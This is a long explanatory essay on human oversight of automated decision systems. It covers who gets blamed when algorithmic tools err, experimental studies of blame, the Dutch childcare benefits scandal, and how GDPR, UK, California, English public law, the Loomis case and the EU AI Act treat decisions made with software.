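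A veto can also protect against sudden drops in a system's accuracy. That accuracy comes from past cases, and it may fall if a software update goes wrong or new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose a reviewer's overrides normally lower accuracy by one percentage point but raise it by 30 points during such a breakdown. Her overrides then improve accuracy overall if breakdowns affect more than about 3 percent of cases. This assumes she can still recognise a bad recommendation after months of good ones. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people who hand over difficult work to a machine lose the skills they would need to take it back.

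Douer and Meyer expect machines to outperform people at more and more of these tasks. They think organisations will have to choose between letting the system act alone and limiting how much they automate. They warn that if organisations instead keep a person in the process only to satisfy a regulation, that person may face unjustified legal liability and blame herself for harm she did little to cause.

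The warning is fair when the operator had no means of spotting the error. But having little control over the decision does not by itself excuse an operator. One who could have spotted the error but never looked would also have had little control, because she was careless.

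## Whether blame reaches the right people

After an accident, people may be as angry at an operator who had no means of seeing the error as at one who never looked for it. Even where there is a responsibility gap, they may blame somebody, most likely whoever was closest to the machine.

We can learn whom people blame only through observation and experiment. The findings don't settle who deserves blame, since the public and juries can be wrong, but whom people blame does affect how people behave. If Herbert expects people to blame him for every unfair rejection, he may care more about protecting himself than about finding the best applicant.

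### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. That person protects the technology, because the system can still seem sound if the person was at fault.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The crew had enough height and time to recover by pushing the nose down, but they did not, and the plane hit the water about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

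The pilots made a basic mistake, but Elish describes several things that made it more likely:

- Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up on this model and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.
- The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, mainly monitoring the systems.
- Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.
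- When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the right move set off the alarm.

French investigators reported a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news coverage focused on the pilots, who the investigators said had lost "cognitive control" of the situation.

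Elish argues that the rules encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A company does something similar if it tests its hiring software without a recruiter and then holds Herbert responsible for everything he and the software produce together.

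Elish relies on press coverage and official reports of a few famous accidents, which don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' complaints of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident.

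Calling blame misplaced also requires a view of how much blame the person deserved. A reader could accept everything Elish reports about Flight 447 and still think professional pilots should know how to recover from a stall.

### Sharing blame with a machine

An experiment can show whom people would have blamed if a human colleague had been in the machine's place, which press coverage can't. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 online participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or another employee. In the story, an investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't indicate which of the two had caused it.

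Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee. The last column gives the effect size *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Error | Employee judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a person | *d* |
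|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination (fourth study) | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

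In every comparison, participants gave the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see AI as less free to choose what it does. In the study that tested this idea, beliefs about freedom statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average difference of about 12. But participants gave their views on freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance.

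Another problem with the scale is that participants could blame only the AI system or the employee, not the bank or the vendor, so blaming the AI system less meant blaming the employee more. They may have done this because they found it odd to hold software responsible, without thinking any worse of the employee.

In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having people rate each party's moral responsibility separately, from 0 to 6. The 1,653 respondents, a representative sample of the German public, read about a physician who examines an image of a patient's breast for a tumour. Either an AI system or a colleague gives the physician advice, which may be right or wrong, and the physician follows or overrules it.

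Respondents assigned the physician slightly more responsibility when the adviser was an AI system (5.22) than when it was a colleague (5.02). They assigned much less to the AI system (1.78) than to the colleague (3.49). When the physician followed wrong advice, respondents assigned an average of 3.56 to the AI system's developers, but only 1.97 to the people who had trained the colleague. They also held the hospital's management more responsible when the bad advice came from AI.

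People gave the person working with the machine more responsibility in both experiments, but the difference was much smaller in the German one. There, the physician made the final decision and was already rated near the top of the scale, which left little room for an increase. Respondents also had the option of blaming the developers and the hospital, and they used it.

Krügel and colleagues nevertheless see signs of a responsibility gap. For wrong diagnoses, the ratings for all the humans added up to 13.7 when AI gave the advice and 15.8 when a colleague did. Including the AI system's own rating almost eliminated the difference. They argue that if software can't be responsible, respondents have taken some responsibility away from those who can. But the total covers six people when a colleague gives the advice and only five when software does, so it would probably fall even if respondents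 held each person just as responsible. Maria doesn't lose anything by having one fewer person to blame, as long as those who were at fault still answer for it.

### Feeling responsible without a choice

People also judge themselves, and their judgment may depend on how many options the machine leaves them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, such as bad weather, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system blocked unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The system never blocked the correct action, but in the last emergency there was no correct action, and the drone crashed whatever participants chose.

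Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt much less responsible than the others. Faas and colleagues give no standardised effect size, but their test statistic implies that the number of available actions accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in the ranked answers, a large effect. The number of actions made no measurable difference to how responsible participants thought the system's developer was.

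The participants with one action were right to feel less responsible, since they could only accept it or do nothing. So this isn't the disappearing responsibility that gap theorists worry about, though it looks like it. Participants with more actions couldn't have prevented the last crash either, yet they felt responsible for it, and those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. People's sense of responsibility seems to depend on whether they appear to have a choice, even if none of the options would help.

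A company could exploit this by leaving its staff one useless alternative. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", arguing that they neither make oversight effective nor provide a basis for holding anyone responsible. A recruiter who is allowed to reject the software's shortlist but has no time to make another is in much the same position.

These results are compatible with the bank studies. People gave more responsibility to the bank employee, who seemed free to question the AI system, while the overseers who had only one possible action gave themselves less. The experiments also measured different things. The overseers reported how they felt about an accident they had just experienced, and some may have taken "responsible" to mean only that they had caused the crash.

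### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

Juries have to decide whether someone was careless, which is a narrower question. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Their randomised study, published in the journal NEJM AI, used two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist fails to notice bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what they heard about AI:

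| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and jurors heard how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The defence did slightly better when the AI also missed the bleed and much worse when the AI found it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", which would explain why information about its errors made them more lenient.

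But the jurors may also have had a good reason to be harsher, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed. How seriously she should have taken the warning depends on how often the system raises false alarms. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show bleeding, and the system flags 9 of them. If it also flags 10 percent of the healthy scans, it raises 99 false alarms, and only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. If it flags 1 percent of the healthy scans instead, nearly half of its flags are correct. A juror who knows only that the system was right this time can't tell whether the radiologist was careless.

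The radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who overlooked a bleed that AI had found. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. When she read it first without AI and then again with the result, 52.9 percent did. She took more care in the second case, so the jurors' leniency seems reasonable. But the experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from that of forming an independent view first. The patient in the story suffered the same brain damage either way, so a hospital might also adopt the second procedure mainly to protect itself.

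The German respondents in the Maria study gave the physician almost the same responsibility for a wrong diagnosis whether she had followed bad advice from AI or overruled good advice. The American jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who disagreed with AI that was right. The Germans were asked about responsibility, and a physician is responsible for her diagnosis however she reached it. The jurors were asked whether the radiologist had been careless, which depends on what warnings the radiologist had.

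The difference between the countries probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found that disagreeing with AI can count against a doctor in both the United States and Germany. They repeated an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) and extended it to Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient who is harmed after her doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The final samples were 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians.

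| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In the second and third rows, the doctor gives the same unusual dose and the patient comes to the same harm. American laypeople and German physicians found the decision more reasonable if AI had recommended it, so the advice gave the doctor some protection from their criticism. Among German laypeople, the difference was not significant. When AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups found it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. A doctor therefore risks most by departing from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice.

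This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because a doctor who follows the AI gets less blame. If doctors expect this, they have a reason to follow the AI even when they suspect it is wrong. But the participants judged short invented stories, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to persuade them. What clinicians have to pay also depends on the law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

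In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the first people to take the blame were the victims. The office that pays benefits, then part of the tax administration, wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Between April 2013 and November 2019 it also used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit its staff should check. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the responsible junior minister, explains how this worked:

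1. The model learned from thousands of applications that officials had already found correct or incorrect.
2. Every month, before payments went out, it gave each application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of mistakes. It considered things like income, debts, living without a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score.
3. The office selected the applications with the highest scores, as many as its staff could handle.
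4. An official compared each selected application with the legal requirements, without knowing its score or why the model had selected it.
5. If something seemed wrong, the official asked for documents. If the applicant didn't send them, or the office failed to record them properly, the applicant could wrongly lose benefit.

Officials therefore made every decision about what an applicant was entitled to. They never saw the score, so they couldn't defer to it, although they may have expected to find mistakes in any file that reached them. They also couldn't tell that nationality had helped determine which files they received.

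A Dutch government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications and that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of them. A missing document could lead to a reduction, so that rate doesn't necessarily show that the model was good at finding mistakes. The office then trained the model on the checked applications, so some of the officials' errors may have led it to rate similar applicants as risky.

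The study also compared 1,200 applications the model had selected with 1,200 the office had selected in other ways, and found no sign that officials treated the first group more harshly. In the childcare sample, 221 applicants selected by the model didn't fully answer a request for information, and officials sent only 71 of them a reminder before cutting or stopping their benefit. In the comparison group, they reminded 14 out of 197. So the model influenced whom the office checked, but the harshness came from the office's general practice. The study is limited because the office's own staff reviewed the files, though two outside professors validated the work, and because the review recorded the procedure without judging whether each decision was right.

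Many people contributed to the harm. Staff added nationality to the model partly because of a fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned this, and after hearing the office's explanation still thought the rules might discriminate in practice. The junior minister admitted in a letter that the office hadn't thought enough about the model's purpose and its results as a whole. The junior minister also admitted that the law was so strict, and the office applied it so strictly, that a small mistake could leave a family with a large debt.

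A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that using the model had stigmatised people and led to unequal treatment. It also found that the model's users had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. That confusion helps to explain why parents were blamed. A parent who had filled in a form wrongly was closest to the error but had no control over the model, the checks or the law.

Blame reached the government later, when the whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election was due. But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government. Also in January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

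The government also promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Public money pays for both the fine and the compensation, so neither penalises the individuals who chose the nationality indicator or skipped the reminders. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims by 2024. At the end of that year it still hadn't decided whether to offer the others anything for the use of the model.

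## When the law counts the decision as a person's

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk model only selected which applications officials checked, and the officials decided what each parent was entitled to. Many legal protections against automated decisions apply only when software decides alone, so the person affected may not have them when an official makes the decision, however much the software influenced it.

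Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the distinction to a 1978 French law, under which a court decision that assessed someone's behaviour could not rest on automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts. Since 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

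Article 22 applies if three conditions are met:

- there is a decision about a person;
- it rests solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so Article 22 covers the version of April's case in which the software rejects her by itself. The company may let software do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, she can still give her side of the story, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied.

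None of this applies if Herbert really makes the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the review is only a token one. But that guidance covers only the last step, and the software's evaluation may have settled the outcome earlier.

The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

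The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

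When software evaluates a case and a person then acts on it, this moves the legal decision from the person's act to the software's evaluation. Even if the bank clerk thought hard about everything else in the file, the score counts as a decision if it almost always settles the matter. April could therefore argue that the ranking was an automated decision even though Herbert signed the rejection. It is less clear whether the vendor would be responsible for it. SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business, but if a vendor only processes applications on an employer's instructions, the employer keeps most of the legal duties.

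The court didn't say how often a person must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The judgment would also be hard to apply to the Dutch risk model, because the officials never saw the scores that had led to parents' files being sent to them.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions about people if it tells them about those decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

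Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The articles do not otherwise define meaningful involvement, but Article 22D lets a minister make regulations that specify what counts.

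The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has tried to fill it in. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives five criteria. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
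- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. They must also act before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

This guidance is still a draft. The ICO had planned to publish the final version in spring 2026, but its consultation ran until 29 May. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming". The five criteria therefore show how the ICO currently reads the law, and it may revise them.

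The ICO's test excludes designers, unlike meaningful human control, under which a designer can satisfy the tracing condition. The UK rule requires someone to consider the particular applicant, which a designer can't do months in advance.

The clinic that gradually relaxed its checks on acne prescriptions would fail the ICO's test after its first 100 patients, because from then on its physicians reviewed prescriptions only after the decision, or reviewed only a sample. In the UK, it would be making solely automated decisions with health data. It would usually need each patient's explicit consent, unless it could show a substantial public interest and met further conditions.

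### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written its test into binding rules. According to Rijo, it finalised them in July 2025, and the duties concerning automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They then define human involvement. Its requirements overlap with the ICO's but are less demanding about what the person must know:

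| | ICO's draft guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Review | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| Power | Can change the decision, at a time when this affects the outcome | Has authority to make or change the decision |

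In California, the decision would probably count as Herbert's if he knew what the ranking meant, read April's application and was free to keep her on the shortlist. In the UK he would also need to understand the system's logic, and Baum and colleagues designed the case so that he can't see why the software ranked her as it did. If the ICO means that he must understand individual recommendations, no decision made with such software could count as his. The ICO more likely means a general understanding that a training course can provide, but its draft doesn't say so.

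California's narrower test also has a disadvantage for April. An earlier draft would have covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, for example by producing a score that was a key factor. The regulator dropped that wording, so a business that gives a qualified reviewer enough authority can avoid the rules even if the score still strongly influences the decision.

### Adding a person can remove the safeguards

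The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human intervention from human involvement. People have a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision, which means they can ask for someone to review it. Human involvement comes before the decision, and if it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and that right doesn't arise.

For April in the UK, the result depends on what Herbert does:

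- If the software rejects her by itself, she can obtain information about the decision, make representations, ask for a human review and contest the outcome.
- If Herbert considers her application properly and rejects her, she has none of these rights.
- If Herbert approves the recommendation by habit, she has all of them, but the company will probably tell her that a person made the decision.

There is a good reason to treat the careful Herbert differently. A right to have a human look at the case adds little if one already has, and without some such line the safeguards would cover every decision that involved a spreadsheet. But the right to information serves a different purpose. Baum and colleagues' Herbert is careful and still can't detect the bias, so this is the version in which April most needs to know that software ranked her. Yet the law gives her no special right to find out. She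 can still ask for a copy of her personal data or bring a discrimination claim, though a claim is difficult to bring if she doesn't know about the ranking.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million because its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. A proper review would have made the suspensions lawful under Article 22, but it would also have meant that the drivers couldn't use that article to contest them. A driver who hadn't committed fraud would have been better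 off only if the reviewer was likely to notice the mistake.

Employers also misjudge whether the law counts their decisions as a person's. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many of them described their recruitment tools as decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. These employers were probably making solely automated decisions without offering the safeguards. The sample is small and self-selected, but employers who volunteer seem more likely than others to be trying to comply.

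The regulator's figures are hard to reconcile with this finding. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1 percent of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if many employers wrongly believe their involvement is meaningful, the survey will have missed them. The assessment also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84 percent said they checked its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. Those answers don't show whether checking ever changes the result.

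A high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question either, as the Spanish police's risk scores showed. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's sound approach, under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The organisation therefore has to show that the assessment was genuine, and it can keep records of what its reviewers read and why they agreed. The 2026 draft likewise tells organisations to record how the person took part.

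### The duty to inquire

When a public official really makes the decision, the safeguards in data protection law do not apply, but other law does. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an existing rule of English public law covers the software as well as the case. The rule comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester.

Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to go back to the earlier council's plan.

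The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

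Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation may not know whether it is any good. If the system materially influences the decision, the authority should therefore make reasonable inquiries into whether it is suitable for the task and how reliable it is. How thorough these inquiries must be depends on the legislation and on how heavily the authority relies on the system.

Suppose an English council must decide whether a homeless woman with a mental illness is vulnerable, which affects whether it has to house her. Software reads her file and classifies her as not vulnerable, and a housing officer turns her down. The officer would ordinarily check the facts about her, for instance by reading a letter from her doctor. On Huq's argument, the council should also find out:

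- whether the software assesses vulnerability in the legal sense, or something else, such as the chance that she will apply again;
- whether anyone has tested it on applicants with illnesses like hers, and what mistakes it made.

If she asks for a review, the reviewing officer has a further duty to reconsider the case actively and independently. Running the same software again and getting the same answer doesn't meet that duty. Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* explains the duty and warns that handing substantive parts of the judgment to AI would undermine it.

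Huq's duty resembles the knowledge condition for moral responsibility because it covers what the decision-maker should have known. But it falls on the authority, which remains legally responsible for the decision, not on the housing officer personally. This is sensible, since an authority can demand test results from a vendor before buying its software.

### When a court will step in

The duty is weaker than it sounds because, according to Huq, it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed (the *Wednesbury* standard). The missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it.

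According to Huq, Paul Craig argues in his textbook on administrative law that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts the *Wednesbury* standard is enough, and suggests that courts could look more closely when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to its decision, and it may be irrational to decide without it.

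The ordinary standard and Craig's approach would probably lead to the same ruling on a council that bought software from a brochure and never asked how it worked. The rulings could differ for a council that ran a small trial and found the results acceptable. Under the ordinary standard, a judge might think the trial poor but still accept that a reasonable council could have relied on it. Craig's approach would let the judge ask whether the trial was good enough for a decision about somebody's home. This difference could decide many cases, since badly designed tests are probably more common than no tests.

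Courts may already be closer to Craig's view than the name *Wednesbury* suggests. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* points out that the intensity of *Wednesbury* review varies with context, and that claimants have won on the duty of inquiry in cases about planning, tax, homelessness and housing for asylum seekers. But a successful claimant usually gets only a fresh decision, and the authority may reach the same result after asking better questions.

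The duty to inquire doesn't help April either if Herbert works for a private company, because it binds only public authorities. She has to rely on data protection and discrimination law, whereas an asylum seeker can also use public law.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has introduced two AI tools for asylum caseworkers. One summarises what applicants said in interviews, and the other searches official information about the countries they fled. Caseworkers still decide each claim. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, examines whether using the tools this way is lawful.

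The government has a large backlog of claims and says that the tools "aid efficiency". In its AI Playbook, it also tells departments to use AI lawfully and to keep meaningful human control "at the right stage". The lawyers accept that speed and lower costs are good aims. But they conclude from public information that the Home Office either isn't following the Playbook in significant respects or gives serious cause for concern that it isn't.

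They mainly object that both tools write new text. An index would point a caseworker to the relevant page of an interview, but a summary replaces the page with a shorter version that may leave out something crucial. The law requires caseworkers to consider all the material facts. In the trial of the summarising tool, 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate. The Home Office hasn't explained in detail how it measured this, or whether the model invented facts or just summarised badly. The lawyers found no accuracy figure for the search tool, only that 5 percent of users were not confident that it was accurate.

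If the 9 percent figure held in everyday use and the errors were independent, a caseworker who relied on 25 summaries would have about a 90 percent chance of using at least one that was inaccurate (1 − 0.91²⁵). She could protect applicants by also reading the whole interview, but then the summary would save her much less time. If she reads only the summary, she cannot tell what it omits.

Baum and colleagues' excuse for Herbert is weaker here because the Home Office's own trial revealed the errors, so even if the caseworker doesn't know about them, her department does.

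The safeguards for automated decisions probably don't apply. A summary isn't clearly a decision, and the caseworker who reads it is meaningfully involved if she considers the claim properly. A lawyer could use the reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that a caseworker who relies entirely on the summary has let the software decide. But that judgment came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

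The duty to inquire is more promising. Following Huq, a court could ask whether the Home Office knew enough about the tool's reliability to depend on it for decisions that may send people back to persecution. The Home Office would reply that it ran a trial and left the decision to trained staff. That may be enough under the ordinary standard, but under Craig's standard it would probably have to explain what counted as an error, how serious the errors were and how caseworkers were supposed to catch them.

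Applicants may never get that far because, as the lawyers understand it, the Home Office doesn't tell asylum seekers that it uses AI on their claims or show them the output. If a summary left out someone's account of torture, they would see only a refusal that didn't mention it, and would probably blame the caseworker. An appeal that looked at the facts again could correct the mistake in that case, but nobody would learn that the tool had caused it.

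### Risk scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS software rated him as a high risk for reoffending. Loomis knew about the software but did not know how it worked. The trial judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

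Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. The system took his sex into account. The score also compared him with groups of other offenders, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all these arguments. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it limited what judges may do with such scores:

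- They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- A score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.
- Judges must state other reasons that independently support the sentence.
- The report that contains the score must come with written warnings. These say, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised doubts about how the system classifies minority offenders.

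The court therefore treated the sentence as the judge's decision, provided the judge could have justified it without the score. This is an odd test of influence, because a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other reasons for a severe sentence, such as the defendant's record, and may sincerely believe they were enough. As with a recruiter who sees the ranking first, nobody can say what the judge would have decided without the score.

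The warnings also differ from what Huq wants authorities to do. The judge learns from them that there are doubts about the system, but not how large the errors are or in which direction they go, and so can't tell how much to discount the score. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. Under a duty to inquire, somebody in the Wisconsin justice system would have had to fix that before relying on the scores.

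### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, even if a person makes the final choice. Herbert's software would therefore be covered. The human oversight duties fall on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mainly a duty of the provider. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in the means or by telling the deployer what to put in place. The overseers must be able to:

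- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, Herbert's company, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and, if the system presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Finally, it must tell job applicants that it is using the system on them. A similar duty to tell people would have helped the asylum seekers in the UK, who can't complain about a tool if they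 don't know it exists.

Neither article imposes a duty on Herbert personally. If he approves every ranking because he has only 90 seconds for each applicant, the Act directs attention to the company that gave him the job without enough support, and to the provider if its software made checking impossible. This matches the view that responsibility should follow authority and ability. But McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains exactly how to comply with the oversight requirement or enforce it. Article 26, for example, sets no minimum time per case. Whether overseers can do what Article 14 expects is also partly a psychological question, which legal drafting can't settle.

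These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the regulation to 24 July, with effect from 27 July. The National Law Review reports a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit and law enforcement. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

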